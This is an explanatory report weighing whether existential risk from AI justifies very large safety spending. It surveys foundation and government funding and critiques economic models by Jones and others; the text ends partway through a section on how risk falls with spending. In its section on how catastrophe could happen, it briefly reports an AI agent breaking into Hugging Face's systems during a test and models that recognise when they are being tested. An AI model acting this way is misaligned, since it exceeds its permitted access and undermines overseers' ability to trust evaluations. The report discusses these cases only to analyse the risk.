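# Whether existential risk from AI justifies very large spending on safety, and how large mobilisations against other risks have worked

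## The case for a mobilisation and what is spent on AI safety now

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing severe harm, and it includes technical research, testing, security and policy. Capability research makes AI systems more capable, whatever its effect on safety. Safety work and capability research both need skilled people and compute (the computing power developers use to train, test and run AI systems), and capability research currently gets far more of each.

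Some economists and AI researchers argue for a mobilisation on AI safety, meaning a deliberate, rapid and large shift of money, people and equipment to one goal, as governments have made in wars and pandemics. Some have in mind several per cent of national income a year. They reason that a larger possible loss justifies spending more to prevent it, and that AI could kill everyone alive, so even a small chance of that would justify enormous sums. The economist Charles Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that avoiding a 1 per cent chance of one death is worth about 100,000 dollars, more than a year's output per person in the United States. Current spending on AI safety is far below any level that this reasoning suggests.

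Hardly anyone disputes that extinction would be a very large loss. People disagree about whether AI has a real chance of causing it, and whether more money would lower that chance. Even if the risk is enormous, there may be no useful way to spend money on reducing it.

### How AI might cause a catastrophe

One worry is misuse, where people with bad intentions use AI to do things that used to take rare expertise. Casper and Mindermann (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of their models helping someone to make a biological weapon. They think a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years. This is a judgement, but not a fringe view, as their research agenda has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

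The other worry is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. Small incidents of this sort have already happened. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Such an intrusion is a long way from extinction, but the trend concerns researchers. Casper and Mindermann note that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI. Some models have also begun to recognise when they are in a test, which makes the results harder to trust.

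### Who pays for AI safety

Most of the countable spending on AI safety comes from foundations. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its funding for AI safety was 168 million dollars in 2024 and 351 million in 2025, and is on course to exceed 1 billion in 2026. It committed 352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, 160 million dollars, supports Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

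These are commitments that organisations may take years to spend. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than 70 million dollars over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and 68 million dollars over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers in the field, also has estimates for the other foundations. Many are best guesses from public information. The figure of 350 million for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, comes from doubling roughly half a year's growth in its published total. Some money may be counted twice, because one funder sometimes gives through another.

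| Funder | 2025 (million dollars) | 2026, expected (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |

Funding from these nine funders totals about 540 million dollars for 2025 and nearly 1.8 billion for 2026, so philanthropic funding has roughly tripled in a year. More than half of it comes from one foundation.

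The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the hardest entry to interpret. At the end of 2025 its stake in the company was worth about 167 billion dollars. That makes it the largest American charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about 41 million dollars that year. In October 2025 it also promised 25 billion dollars for health and "AI resilience", with no time frame (WTOP, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). *Resilience in the age of AI*, by Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, gives a single figure for both purposes. Nobody outside the foundation can therefore say how much of the 25 billion dollars will go to safety, or when.

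The OpenAI Foundation plans to give at least 1 billion dollars in 2026, and Observer (2026) lists life sciences, jobs and community programmes among the uses. By October it had announced 100 million dollars for life sciences and, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026), 250 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes another 50 million given to local nonprofits for social services, the arts and journalism. Zaremba wrote that the foundation was completing grants of more than 130 million for resilience, which is about a quarter of the total of these four sums. Resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. The 250 million in the table is extrapolated from the resilience grants, and is probably a high estimate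 of spending on existential risk.

Other large foundations are also starting programmes that cover AI alongside other technologies. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced 100 million dollars over five years, to be shared between AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

Britain has the clearest recent figures of any government. Its October 2026 budget contained an AI package meant to spread the opportunities of AI, help British AI firms grow and protect the country from threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The package is worth more than 700 million pounds, of which at least 415 million is for security, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by the trade association techUK. The security money includes an additional 120 million pounds (roughly 160 million dollars) for the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most powerful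 models before their release. The rest pays for a biosecurity initiative (165 million), a centre for finding software vulnerabilities (70 million) and the first phase of a national "cyber shield" (60 million). Security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models influenced the timing; The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions them and the pressure they put on governments.

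The institute also set up the Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers anywhere in the world. OpenAI gave it 7.5 million dollars in February 2026, and Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) describes the project as one of the largest dedicated funds of its kind. Total public spending is higher than the British figures because the United States, Japan and South Korea also have government institutes. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is an office within the national standards agency.

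Some support comes as compute instead of money. NVIDIA has promised $250 million worth over five years, or $50 million a year. Britain's biosecurity initiative will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. The companies presumably value such credits at the prices they charge customers, in which case the gift costs them less than the stated amount.

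Little is known about what the AI laboratories themselves spend on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint AI Safety Fund in late 2023, with help from several philanthropists. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts it at just over 10 million dollars. Spending inside the companies must be much larger, since each employs its own safety researchers and gives them compute, but the companies do not publish those budgets. Their statements are usually no more exact than OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which says the company invests "heavily" in alignment and safety research.

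### Why the totals disagree

There is no agreed figure for AI safety funding, even for past years. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future donations, counts only "strict-safety" funding, and one of its comparisons implies a total of a little under 220 million dollars for 2025. Coefficient Giving alone reports 351 million for that year. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 400 million for the same foundation, because its compiler added up public grants from two of the foundation's funds, and about 540 million for the nine funders together. The highest total is two and a half times the lowest because the sources count different things.

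Funders differ on whether to count biosecurity as AI safety spending. Coefficient Giving has committed more than 150 million dollars to biosecurity so far in 2026 and counts this separately from AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation includes biosecurity under AI resilience, and the British government includes it under AI security. Both choices are reasonable, because better detection of new diseases would help against an engineered pandemic whether or not the attacker had used AI. Counting biosecurity as AI safety in every case would raise the total by hundreds of millions of dollars.

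OpenAI's cyberdefence programme is harder to classify. In September 2026 the company committed 1 billion dollars to help operators of essential American services defend themselves, through AI tools, training and technical aid, according to The Straits Times. If this counts as safety spending, it is as large as everything Coefficient Giving expects to commit in the year. The programme may well prevent harm, but it also brings OpenAI's products to new customers and does little to reduce the chance that people lose control of a future AI system. A count of spending on existential risk should therefore leave most of it out.

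The laboratories' internal work raises the same difficulty, and would do so even if they published their accounts. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some respects and also easier to sell, so the researchers' salaries could be counted as either safety spending or product development.

### Safety spending beside AI investment

None of these uncertainties is large enough to close the gap between spending on safety and spending on AI as a whole. Amazon plans about 220 billion dollars of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to 205 billion, Microsoft about 170 billion and Meta up to 145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Together they plan to spend up to 740 billion dollars, much of it on AI data centres and chips. The foundations' 1.8 billion is about one dollar for every 400 these companies plan to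 spend.

That comparison is rough, because capital spending is an imperfect measure of spending on capability research. It covers data centres that also serve paying customers and run safety experiments, and it leaves out salaries. The safety figure also excludes whatever the laboratories spend internally. If this internal spending were five times as large as all the foundations' giving, the ratio would still be about 70 to one.

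The ratio has been moving in safety's favour, though. The same four companies spent about 410 billion dollars in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026), roughly 750 times the foundations' 540 million. Safety money has grown faster than capital spending, but from a tiny base, and the absolute gap has widened by more than 300 billion dollars.

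One per cent of American output is about 290 billion dollars. The foundations' expected giving for 2026 is about 0.006 per cent of output, while the four companies' capital spending, some of it abroad, equals about 2.5 per cent. Private companies are therefore already shifting resources on roughly the scale that advocates of a safety mobilisation want, but they are doing so to build and sell AI.

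### Proposals to spend more

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, set the best-known target. It called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Other proposals would reserve a share of compute instead. A ratio makes safety spending grow with the danger, because companies that spent more on capability would also have to spend more on safety. But it is hard to check, since outsiders see neither the research budget nor the part of it that counts as safety. If only a tenth of the four companies' capital spending served research, a third of that would be about 25 billion dollars a year, some fourteen times what the foundations expect to give.

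Samuel Hammond proposed something quite different in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The American government would run a joint project with the leading AI companies, and would compel them to take part. Hammond gave it five functions:

- bringing the companies' leaders together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols;
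- building government data centres with no connection to outside networks;
- requiring the companies to collaborate on safety research, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities;
- giving outside scientists large models to study from the inside;
- providing a platform on which the government could train models for its own use.

Research would fall into tiers, like those for biological laboratories. Low-risk work would continue as before, medium-risk work would need confidential disclosure and outside audits, and the most dangerous training runs could take place only in government data centres.

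Hammond put the cost at "several billion dollars". The original Manhattan Project cost 24 billion in 2023 money, and training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cost at most 200 million. Hammond wanted the government to build models well beyond what companies could afford, so that researchers would encounter dangerous behaviour early and under containment. If alignment turned out to be as hard as the pessimists fear, the project would at least produce evidence for shutting the whole enterprise down. A large part of the money would therefore pay for capability research, by the definition above, with a safety purpose. Companies now plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a few billion would no longer put a government ahead of them.

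Of the three, the *Singapore Consensus* describes the work in the most detail but is the least specific about money. In its introduction, Casper and Mindermann ask for "accelerated public and private investment in research", so that safety keeps pace with commercial growth in capability, but they give no figure. They list problems to fund in four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, monitoring and controlling systems once they are running, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. They also point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents but developers did not use them, which weakens the case for simply funding more research. In child protection, for instance, they consider the science comparatively mature and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. Stronger incentives might do more there than more research funding.

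### How much, how fast and on what

Whether to "spend more on AI safety" is at least three questions, though people who debate these proposals often treat it as one. Evidence on one of the questions may have no bearing on the others.

The value of the lives at risk can justify a society spending a very large total sum if doing so would remove the danger, but it is not evidence that the spending would work or that the money should be spent this year.

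How fast to spend the money is a separate question from how much to spend. Twenty-five billion dollars over five years is 5 billion a year, nearly three times what the nine foundations expect to give in 2026. Over twenty-five years it is 1 billion a year, less than Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. Coefficient Giving argues for speed because organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money today worth more than money in two years. It has shortened its own procedures, and approved one 10 million dollar grant 12 days after the first conversation. But it also names staff time as the main limit on its work and expects to keep refusing many good proposals. Much more AI philanthropy may be on its way to a field with few experienced researchers, so somebody who accepts the total could still think the money should arrive gradually.

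The choice of which projects to fund may matter most, because the word "safety" covers work with conflicting aims. That 10 million dollar grant went to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Hammond's sealed data centres would also count as safety spending, although their purpose is to train models more powerful than any yet built.

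## How much spending the lives at risk would justify

The economic case for a safety mobilisation starts from the value of a statistical life, the sum a government agency is prepared to spend to prevent one expected death. American agencies already use this value to decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth its cost. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay 1,000 dollars to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay 10 million dollars, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in this group is 10 million dollars.

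Economists estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death by asking them or by observing their choices. American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that employers pay for dangerous work, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The estimates are rough. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per death prevented, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

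*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at 10 million dollars, which implies that a person would pay up to 100,000 dollars to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death from AI. That can exceed a year's GDP per person, about 85,000 dollars, because the risk threatens all of someone's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. If the danger arrives within two decades, the sum comes to roughly 5 per cent of income a year until then.

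This is an upper limit, because it is what people would pay to remove the whole risk for certain. Real spending would remove only some of the risk at best, so Jones built a model to work out how much spending would still be worthwhile.

### Jones's model

A typical person has income $y$, spends $x$ of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, $c = y - x$. At the end of the period there is a single chance, $\delta(x)$, that everyone dies, and this chance falls as $x$ rises. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

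$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V$$

Here $u(c)$ is the satisfaction from consuming $c$, $V$ is the value of all the life that follows, and $\beta$ discounts that value because it lies in the future. At the best level of spending, one more dollar does equal good in either use:

$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V$$

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Multiplying both sides by $x$ and dividing by $u'(c)\,c$ turns the left side into $x/c$. If $s$ is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, $x/c$ is the same as $s/(1-s)$, and the condition becomes

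$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta(x) \times \frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}$$

Here $\eta$ is the elasticity of risk to spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The last factor is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. The average American consumes about 56,000 dollars a year, so a life worth 10 million dollars is worth about 180 years of consumption.

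Jones first tries deliberately low values. An elasticity of 0.01 means that 1 per cent more spending would lower a 1 per cent risk only to 0.9999 per cent. Even so,

$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%$$

which suggests spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP. The elasticity and the risk both change as spending rises, though, so a proper answer needs a formula for how the risk responds to money. Jones uses

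$$\delta(x) = (1-\phi)\,\delta_0 + \phi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha N x}$$

With no spending, the risk is $\delta_0$. Spending can remove at most a share $\phi$ of it. $N$ is the number of people who each spend $x$, and $\alpha$ is the effectiveness of their total spending. The exponential gives diminishing returns because each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the removable risk that remains. Since $\alpha$ is hard to judge directly, Jones sets it by asking how much of the removable risk a year's GDP would eliminate.

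| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | 10 million dollars | 5 to 15 million dollars |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones also discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, and assumes that doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was. The baseline gives future generations no weight. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, as stated in slides from August 2025.

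The model then gives these answers, changing one assumption at a time:

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life worth 5 million dollars | 8.3% |
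| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

If each dollar reduces the risk more, the best amount to spend can fall, because less money is needed to remove the risk. The last row adds future people equal in number to those alive now. Jones values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old American, because they would have their whole lives ahead of them. Including them triples the value at stake but less than doubles the best amount to spend.

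To allow for uncertainty, Jones drew 10 million combinations of assumptions at random from the ranges in the first table, treating every value in a range as equally likely. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the draws and zero in 33 per cent. Giving a future generation some weight raised the average to 18.4 per cent. Letting the risk run up to 10 per cent, again with no weight on future generations, raised the average to 20.7 per cent.

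Zero is the best amount when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

$$\xi \times T \times \text{WTP} < 1$$

where $\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, $T$ is the number of years until the danger arrives, and WTP is the willingness to pay to remove the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. By the end of a ten-year wait, and after discounting, a remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption. The removable risk is half of 1 per cent, so WTP is 0.6. The baseline product is $0.5 \times 10 \times 0.6 = 3$, comfortably above 1. If money were a fifth as effective, it would be 0.6 and the best policy would be to spend nothing. The same is true if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

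### A problem with the ten-year cost

The baseline result does not fit the simple calculation that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP costs about 13,400 dollars per person a year, or 134,000 dollars over the ten years. According to Jones's results, this lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At 10 million dollars a life, that reduction is worth about 33,000 dollars per person. People would be paying about four times what the reduction is worth to them, and more than the 100,000 dollars they would pay to eliminate the whole risk.

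This looks like a mismatch of units. The risk function includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending, but the cost side includes only one year of lost consumption. Solving Jones's equation with this mismatch reproduces the 15.8 per cent exactly. The mismatch also explains why $T$ appears in the condition for spending nothing. If every year's cost is included, $T$ drops out of the condition, the baseline product falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best amount to spend at baseline is zero.

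For a ten-year wait, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 8.3 per cent of GDP that Jones reports for a risk of 0.5 per cent is therefore the right amount for a risk of 5 per cent, and the 15.8 per cent is right for a risk of 10 per cent. With the baseline effectiveness, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above roughly 2.4 per cent. If the spending has to last ten years, the 1.8 per cent in the worked example also shrinks to about 0.18 per cent a year, which would still be some 50 billion dollars a year in the United States.

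So the model can still support very large budgets, but only for people who think the risk is higher, or the money more effective, than Jones's baseline assumes. Many researchers do think the risk is higher. The survey Jones cites, of more than 2,500 of them, had a median estimate of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. The simulation gives weaker support for large budgets, because its main version has no risks above 2 per cent and the correction would move many more of its draws to zero. The abstract of the published chapter keeps Jones's original conclusion that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios.

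The simple calculation is more reliable and works well as a break-even test. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about 8,500 dollars. That is worth paying if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk. In the August slides, Jones also makes the more modest claim that spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, about 100 billion dollars, is "straightforward to justify". Ten years at that rate would break even if it removed about one thirty-fifth of a 1 per cent risk. The 100 billion dollars for a single year is more than 50 times what the nine foundations expect to give in 2026.

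### A planner who can buy complete safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get higher figures by asking a different question. They consider the moment when AI takes over the world's main decisions, and ask how much of everyone's consumption a benevolent planner would give up, every year for ever, to be certain that the AI's goals will not conflict with human welfare, either then or later.

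With a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 per cent chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption, the low end of the results. The figure is about 25 per cent if AI makes the economy grow by 30 per cent a year and the planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year. To avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption.

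This calculation assumes that the payment removes the risk completely. Growiec and Prettner have no equivalent of Jones's risk function, which relates spending to risk, so their figures are upper limits on spending and do not estimate what a given budget would achieve. The limits are high partly because the future at stake is so rich. Growiec and Prettner consider growth rates from 5 to 40 per cent a year, and the planner in their model gains the same satisfaction from every doubling of consumption, however high consumption already is.

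They regard that last assumption as cautious. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as most studies of individual behaviour suggest, the planner would give up almost everything to avoid extinction and would often prefer not to build the AI. In their main case, the highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28 per cent.

The model also relies on a less visible assumption about the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. If the ratio were 100, the lowest willingness to pay for the two 1 per cent risks would fall from 12 per cent of consumption to about 6 per cent. The "at least 10 per cent" figure is therefore less robust than it looks, though 6 per cent is still a great deal of money.

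Growiec and Prettner also say that the 10 per cent holds even for Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the risk of extinction below 0.01 per cent. This is misleading because they calculate willingness to pay on the assumption that AI is already taking over, and their own illustration of LeCun's view puts the chance of a takeover at only 0.5 per cent. Someone with LeCun's views setting a budget today would offer far less.

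### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley's approach is the closest to how governments already make decisions. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk of such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1.85 per cent. On that estimate, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within the decade, the same figure Jones uses for AI alone.

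Shulman and Thornley list measures that would cost the United States less than 400 billion dollars over ten years, and judge that these would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If a catastrophe kills at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. Valued at 7 million dollars each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost now and receives the whole benefit ten years later. Discounted at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate American agencies use, the benefit is still 646 billion dollars.

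Those are their cautious assumptions. Their best guess is that the measures would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, the $11.8 million value of life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

These sums are large but far below several per cent of national income: 400 billion dollars over ten years is about 0.14 per cent of American output a year. Most of the money would go on defences against pandemics. Shulman and Thornley make a good case that governments spend too little on catastrophes in general, but their budget gives AI safety and governance at most 10 billion dollars over the decade, an average of 1 billion a year. The nine foundations now expect to give nearly twice that annual amount in 2026.

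### The weight of future generations

None of these calculations depends on counting future people, although many advocates of work on existential risk care most about them. Longtermists, who give special importance to humanity's far future, often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. If so, even a tiny reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice by the present generation.

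Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think democratic governments should not base policy on this argument. Many citizens reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. The argument would also justify extreme measures. A government that followed it consistently might pay researchers high salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or keep sealed underground colonies ready to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care and the arts. Voters would soon remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley think voters would be entitled to do so.

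In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend on future generations as much as living citizens are willing to pay for that purpose. If Americans were willing to give an average of 5 dollars a year, the government could spend 1.65 billion dollars annually on projects such as refuges, which would save few people alive today but would help a few survivors rebuild after a catastrophe.

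They also expect the extra longtermist spending to buy little additional safety, partly because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and partly because protective measures make one another less useful. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10 per cent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and better detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would then remove only a quarter of a point.

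This argument is convincing as long as the cheap and effective measures exist. If reducing the risk from AI required a very expensive programme, perhaps one that paid off only after decades, the programme might fail a cost-benefit test that counts only people now alive, while a longtermist would still accept it.

### Everyone dying at once

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from standard surveys and wage studies of small, separate changes in risk, around 1 in 10,000. Jones applies them to a risk a hundred times larger. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid the large one. Jones's model partly accounts for this, because each dollar is worth more to people as their consumption falls.

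It is harder to know whether extinction is worse than, less bad than or as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, points out that Jones's model has to assume the two are equally bad. Lashkari raised the same doubt in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, presented at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference.

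Extinction may be worse than the same number of separate deaths. When one person dies, their children and friends live on, and so does everything else they cared about. Growiec and Prettner also argue from evolution that people should be more averse to a shared risk of death than to an equal private one, because a population can make up for scattered deaths by having more children but cannot recover if everyone dies. If they are right, the ordinary value of a life is too low for valuing extinction risk.

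Chevalier has evidence for spending less. She divided what the United States has spent on defence against asteroids by the expected number of American lives saved. The implied value of a life was about 750,000 dollars, a tenth of the 7.5 million that she takes as Jones's benchmark. With her figure, avoiding a 1 per cent risk would be worth 7,500 dollars a person instead of 75,000, and most of the case for spending several per cent of GDP would disappear.

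Her calculation is a weak guide to what people would be willing to pay, though, because it measures the average cost of the protection, and people often pay much less for something than the most they would pay. If a cheap spacecraft can deflect an asteroid, a small budget does not mean that the public puts a low value on survival. Chevalier herself notes that her estimate assumes constant returns to spending, and that the low figure might instead come from the public's difficulty in judging tiny probabilities. She also calls Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, seemingly "incontrovertible". Her evidence is more useful for predicting what governments are likely to spend than for deciding what they should spend.

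She also raises the problem that other governments could leave the United States to pay for safety, since preventing extinction protects everyone, including those who contributed nothing. A country that buys vaccines, by contrast, can give them to its own citizens first. Jones's single representative person, who both pays and benefits, is therefore a poor description of how the money would be raised, although safety is worth no less to Americans.

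### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones starts with the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP, through lower economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar effort might be worthwhile.

The 4 per cent of GDP "spent" was lost output rather than a budget anyone had voted for. Output fell because shops and factories closed and people stayed at home, some out of fear and some because governments told them to. This shows that people will bear large economic losses when a disease is killing their neighbours, but not that a government could find useful projects for the same amount of money. Closing a restaurant takes no preparation, whereas a research programme needs trained people and something for them to work on.

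The comparison has other weaknesses. Chevalier notes that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves and their families. The danger from Covid-19 was also visible and well understood, and the mortality figure comes from a disaster that happened. Lashkari describes the risk from AI as more speculative and the necessary investment as less clear.

Jones concedes much of this, saying that the analogy has many limitations, that the pandemic was relatively short and that there is little sense that 4 per cent was the right amount. To show that it might have been too low, Jones cites earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, which found that society would have paid 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent. But that result also comes from multiplying a risk by the value of a life, so it is not independent support for doing the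 same with AI. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones used the pandemic only to show that large spending to prevent deaths is easy to justify, whether or not the amount was right, and the example does support that narrower claim.

### The assumed effect of spending

The result therefore depends almost entirely on how much safety a dollar buys, which is the least supported assumption. Jones gives no data to show that half of the risk is removable, or that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable risk. The August slides introduce the model with the words "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper, also asked how much risk reduction the author assumes per dollar.

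Shulman and Thornley assume that spending 400 billion dollars would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the first 400 billion would lower the risk from AI by about 0.005 points. This roughly twentyfold gap matters much more than whether a life is worth 7 million dollars or 12 million, though the comparison is imperfect because most of Shulman and Thornley's measures concern pandemics and nuclear war.

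They defend their number by considering a large set of possible worlds that fit everything known about the present one. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, and call this a low bar. For pandemics they can also use the historical record, but there is no comparable record for AI. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century and costs the United States about 16 trillion dollars, so reducing the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth 32 billion dollars a year.

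Jones handles the uncertainty by running a simulation. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," Jones told Gilson, while insisting that it is far above present spending. Trying many values is better than relying on one, but the ranges are themselves assumptions. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99 per cent of the removable risk, with every value equally likely, so the share is below a tenth in only about one draw in ten. Someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, at any price, would give those low values much more weight. The formula also excludes the possibility that spending increases the risk, although the forum commenter notes that people in the field accuse one another of increasing it.

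A safety budget may not be able to buy some of the most promising measures. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so spending on safety and the pace of AI are not really separate choices. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, written after he heard Jones's paper at a conference. He writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. Gans gives no argument for the claim that nothing else would work, and many safety researchers would reject it. If he were right, safety would mainly require people to give up or wait for the benefits of AI, and a research budget of any size would do little.

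## Whether spending should rise in proportion to the stakes

If AI put ten times as many lives at risk, a society should sometimes spend ten times as much on safety and sometimes only twice as much. The right increase depends on the marginal return, which is the risk reduction that the next unit of spending buys, and on how quickly that return falls as spending rises.

Suppose a society stands to lose $L$, and that after it spends $x$ on prevention the loss still has a probability $p(x)$ of happening. The society wants the lowest total of spending and expected loss:

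$$x + L\,p(x)$$

Another dollar is worth spending as long as it lowers the expected loss by more than a dollar. The best amount is therefore the point where

$$-L\,p'(x) = 1$$

With 1 trillion dollars at stake, the society should stop spending when another billion would lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, because that reduction is worth exactly 1 billion. With 10 trillion at stake, it should continue until another billion would lower the risk by only 0.01 points. How much more it has to spend to reach that point depends on the shape of $p(x)$.

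### Three ways for risk to fall

Risk might fall exponentially, with each extra dollar removing the same fraction of whatever risk remains, as Jones assumes for the removable part of the risk from AI. Then

$$p(x) = p_0\,e^{-kx} \quad\text{and}\quad x^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln(k\,p_0 L)$$

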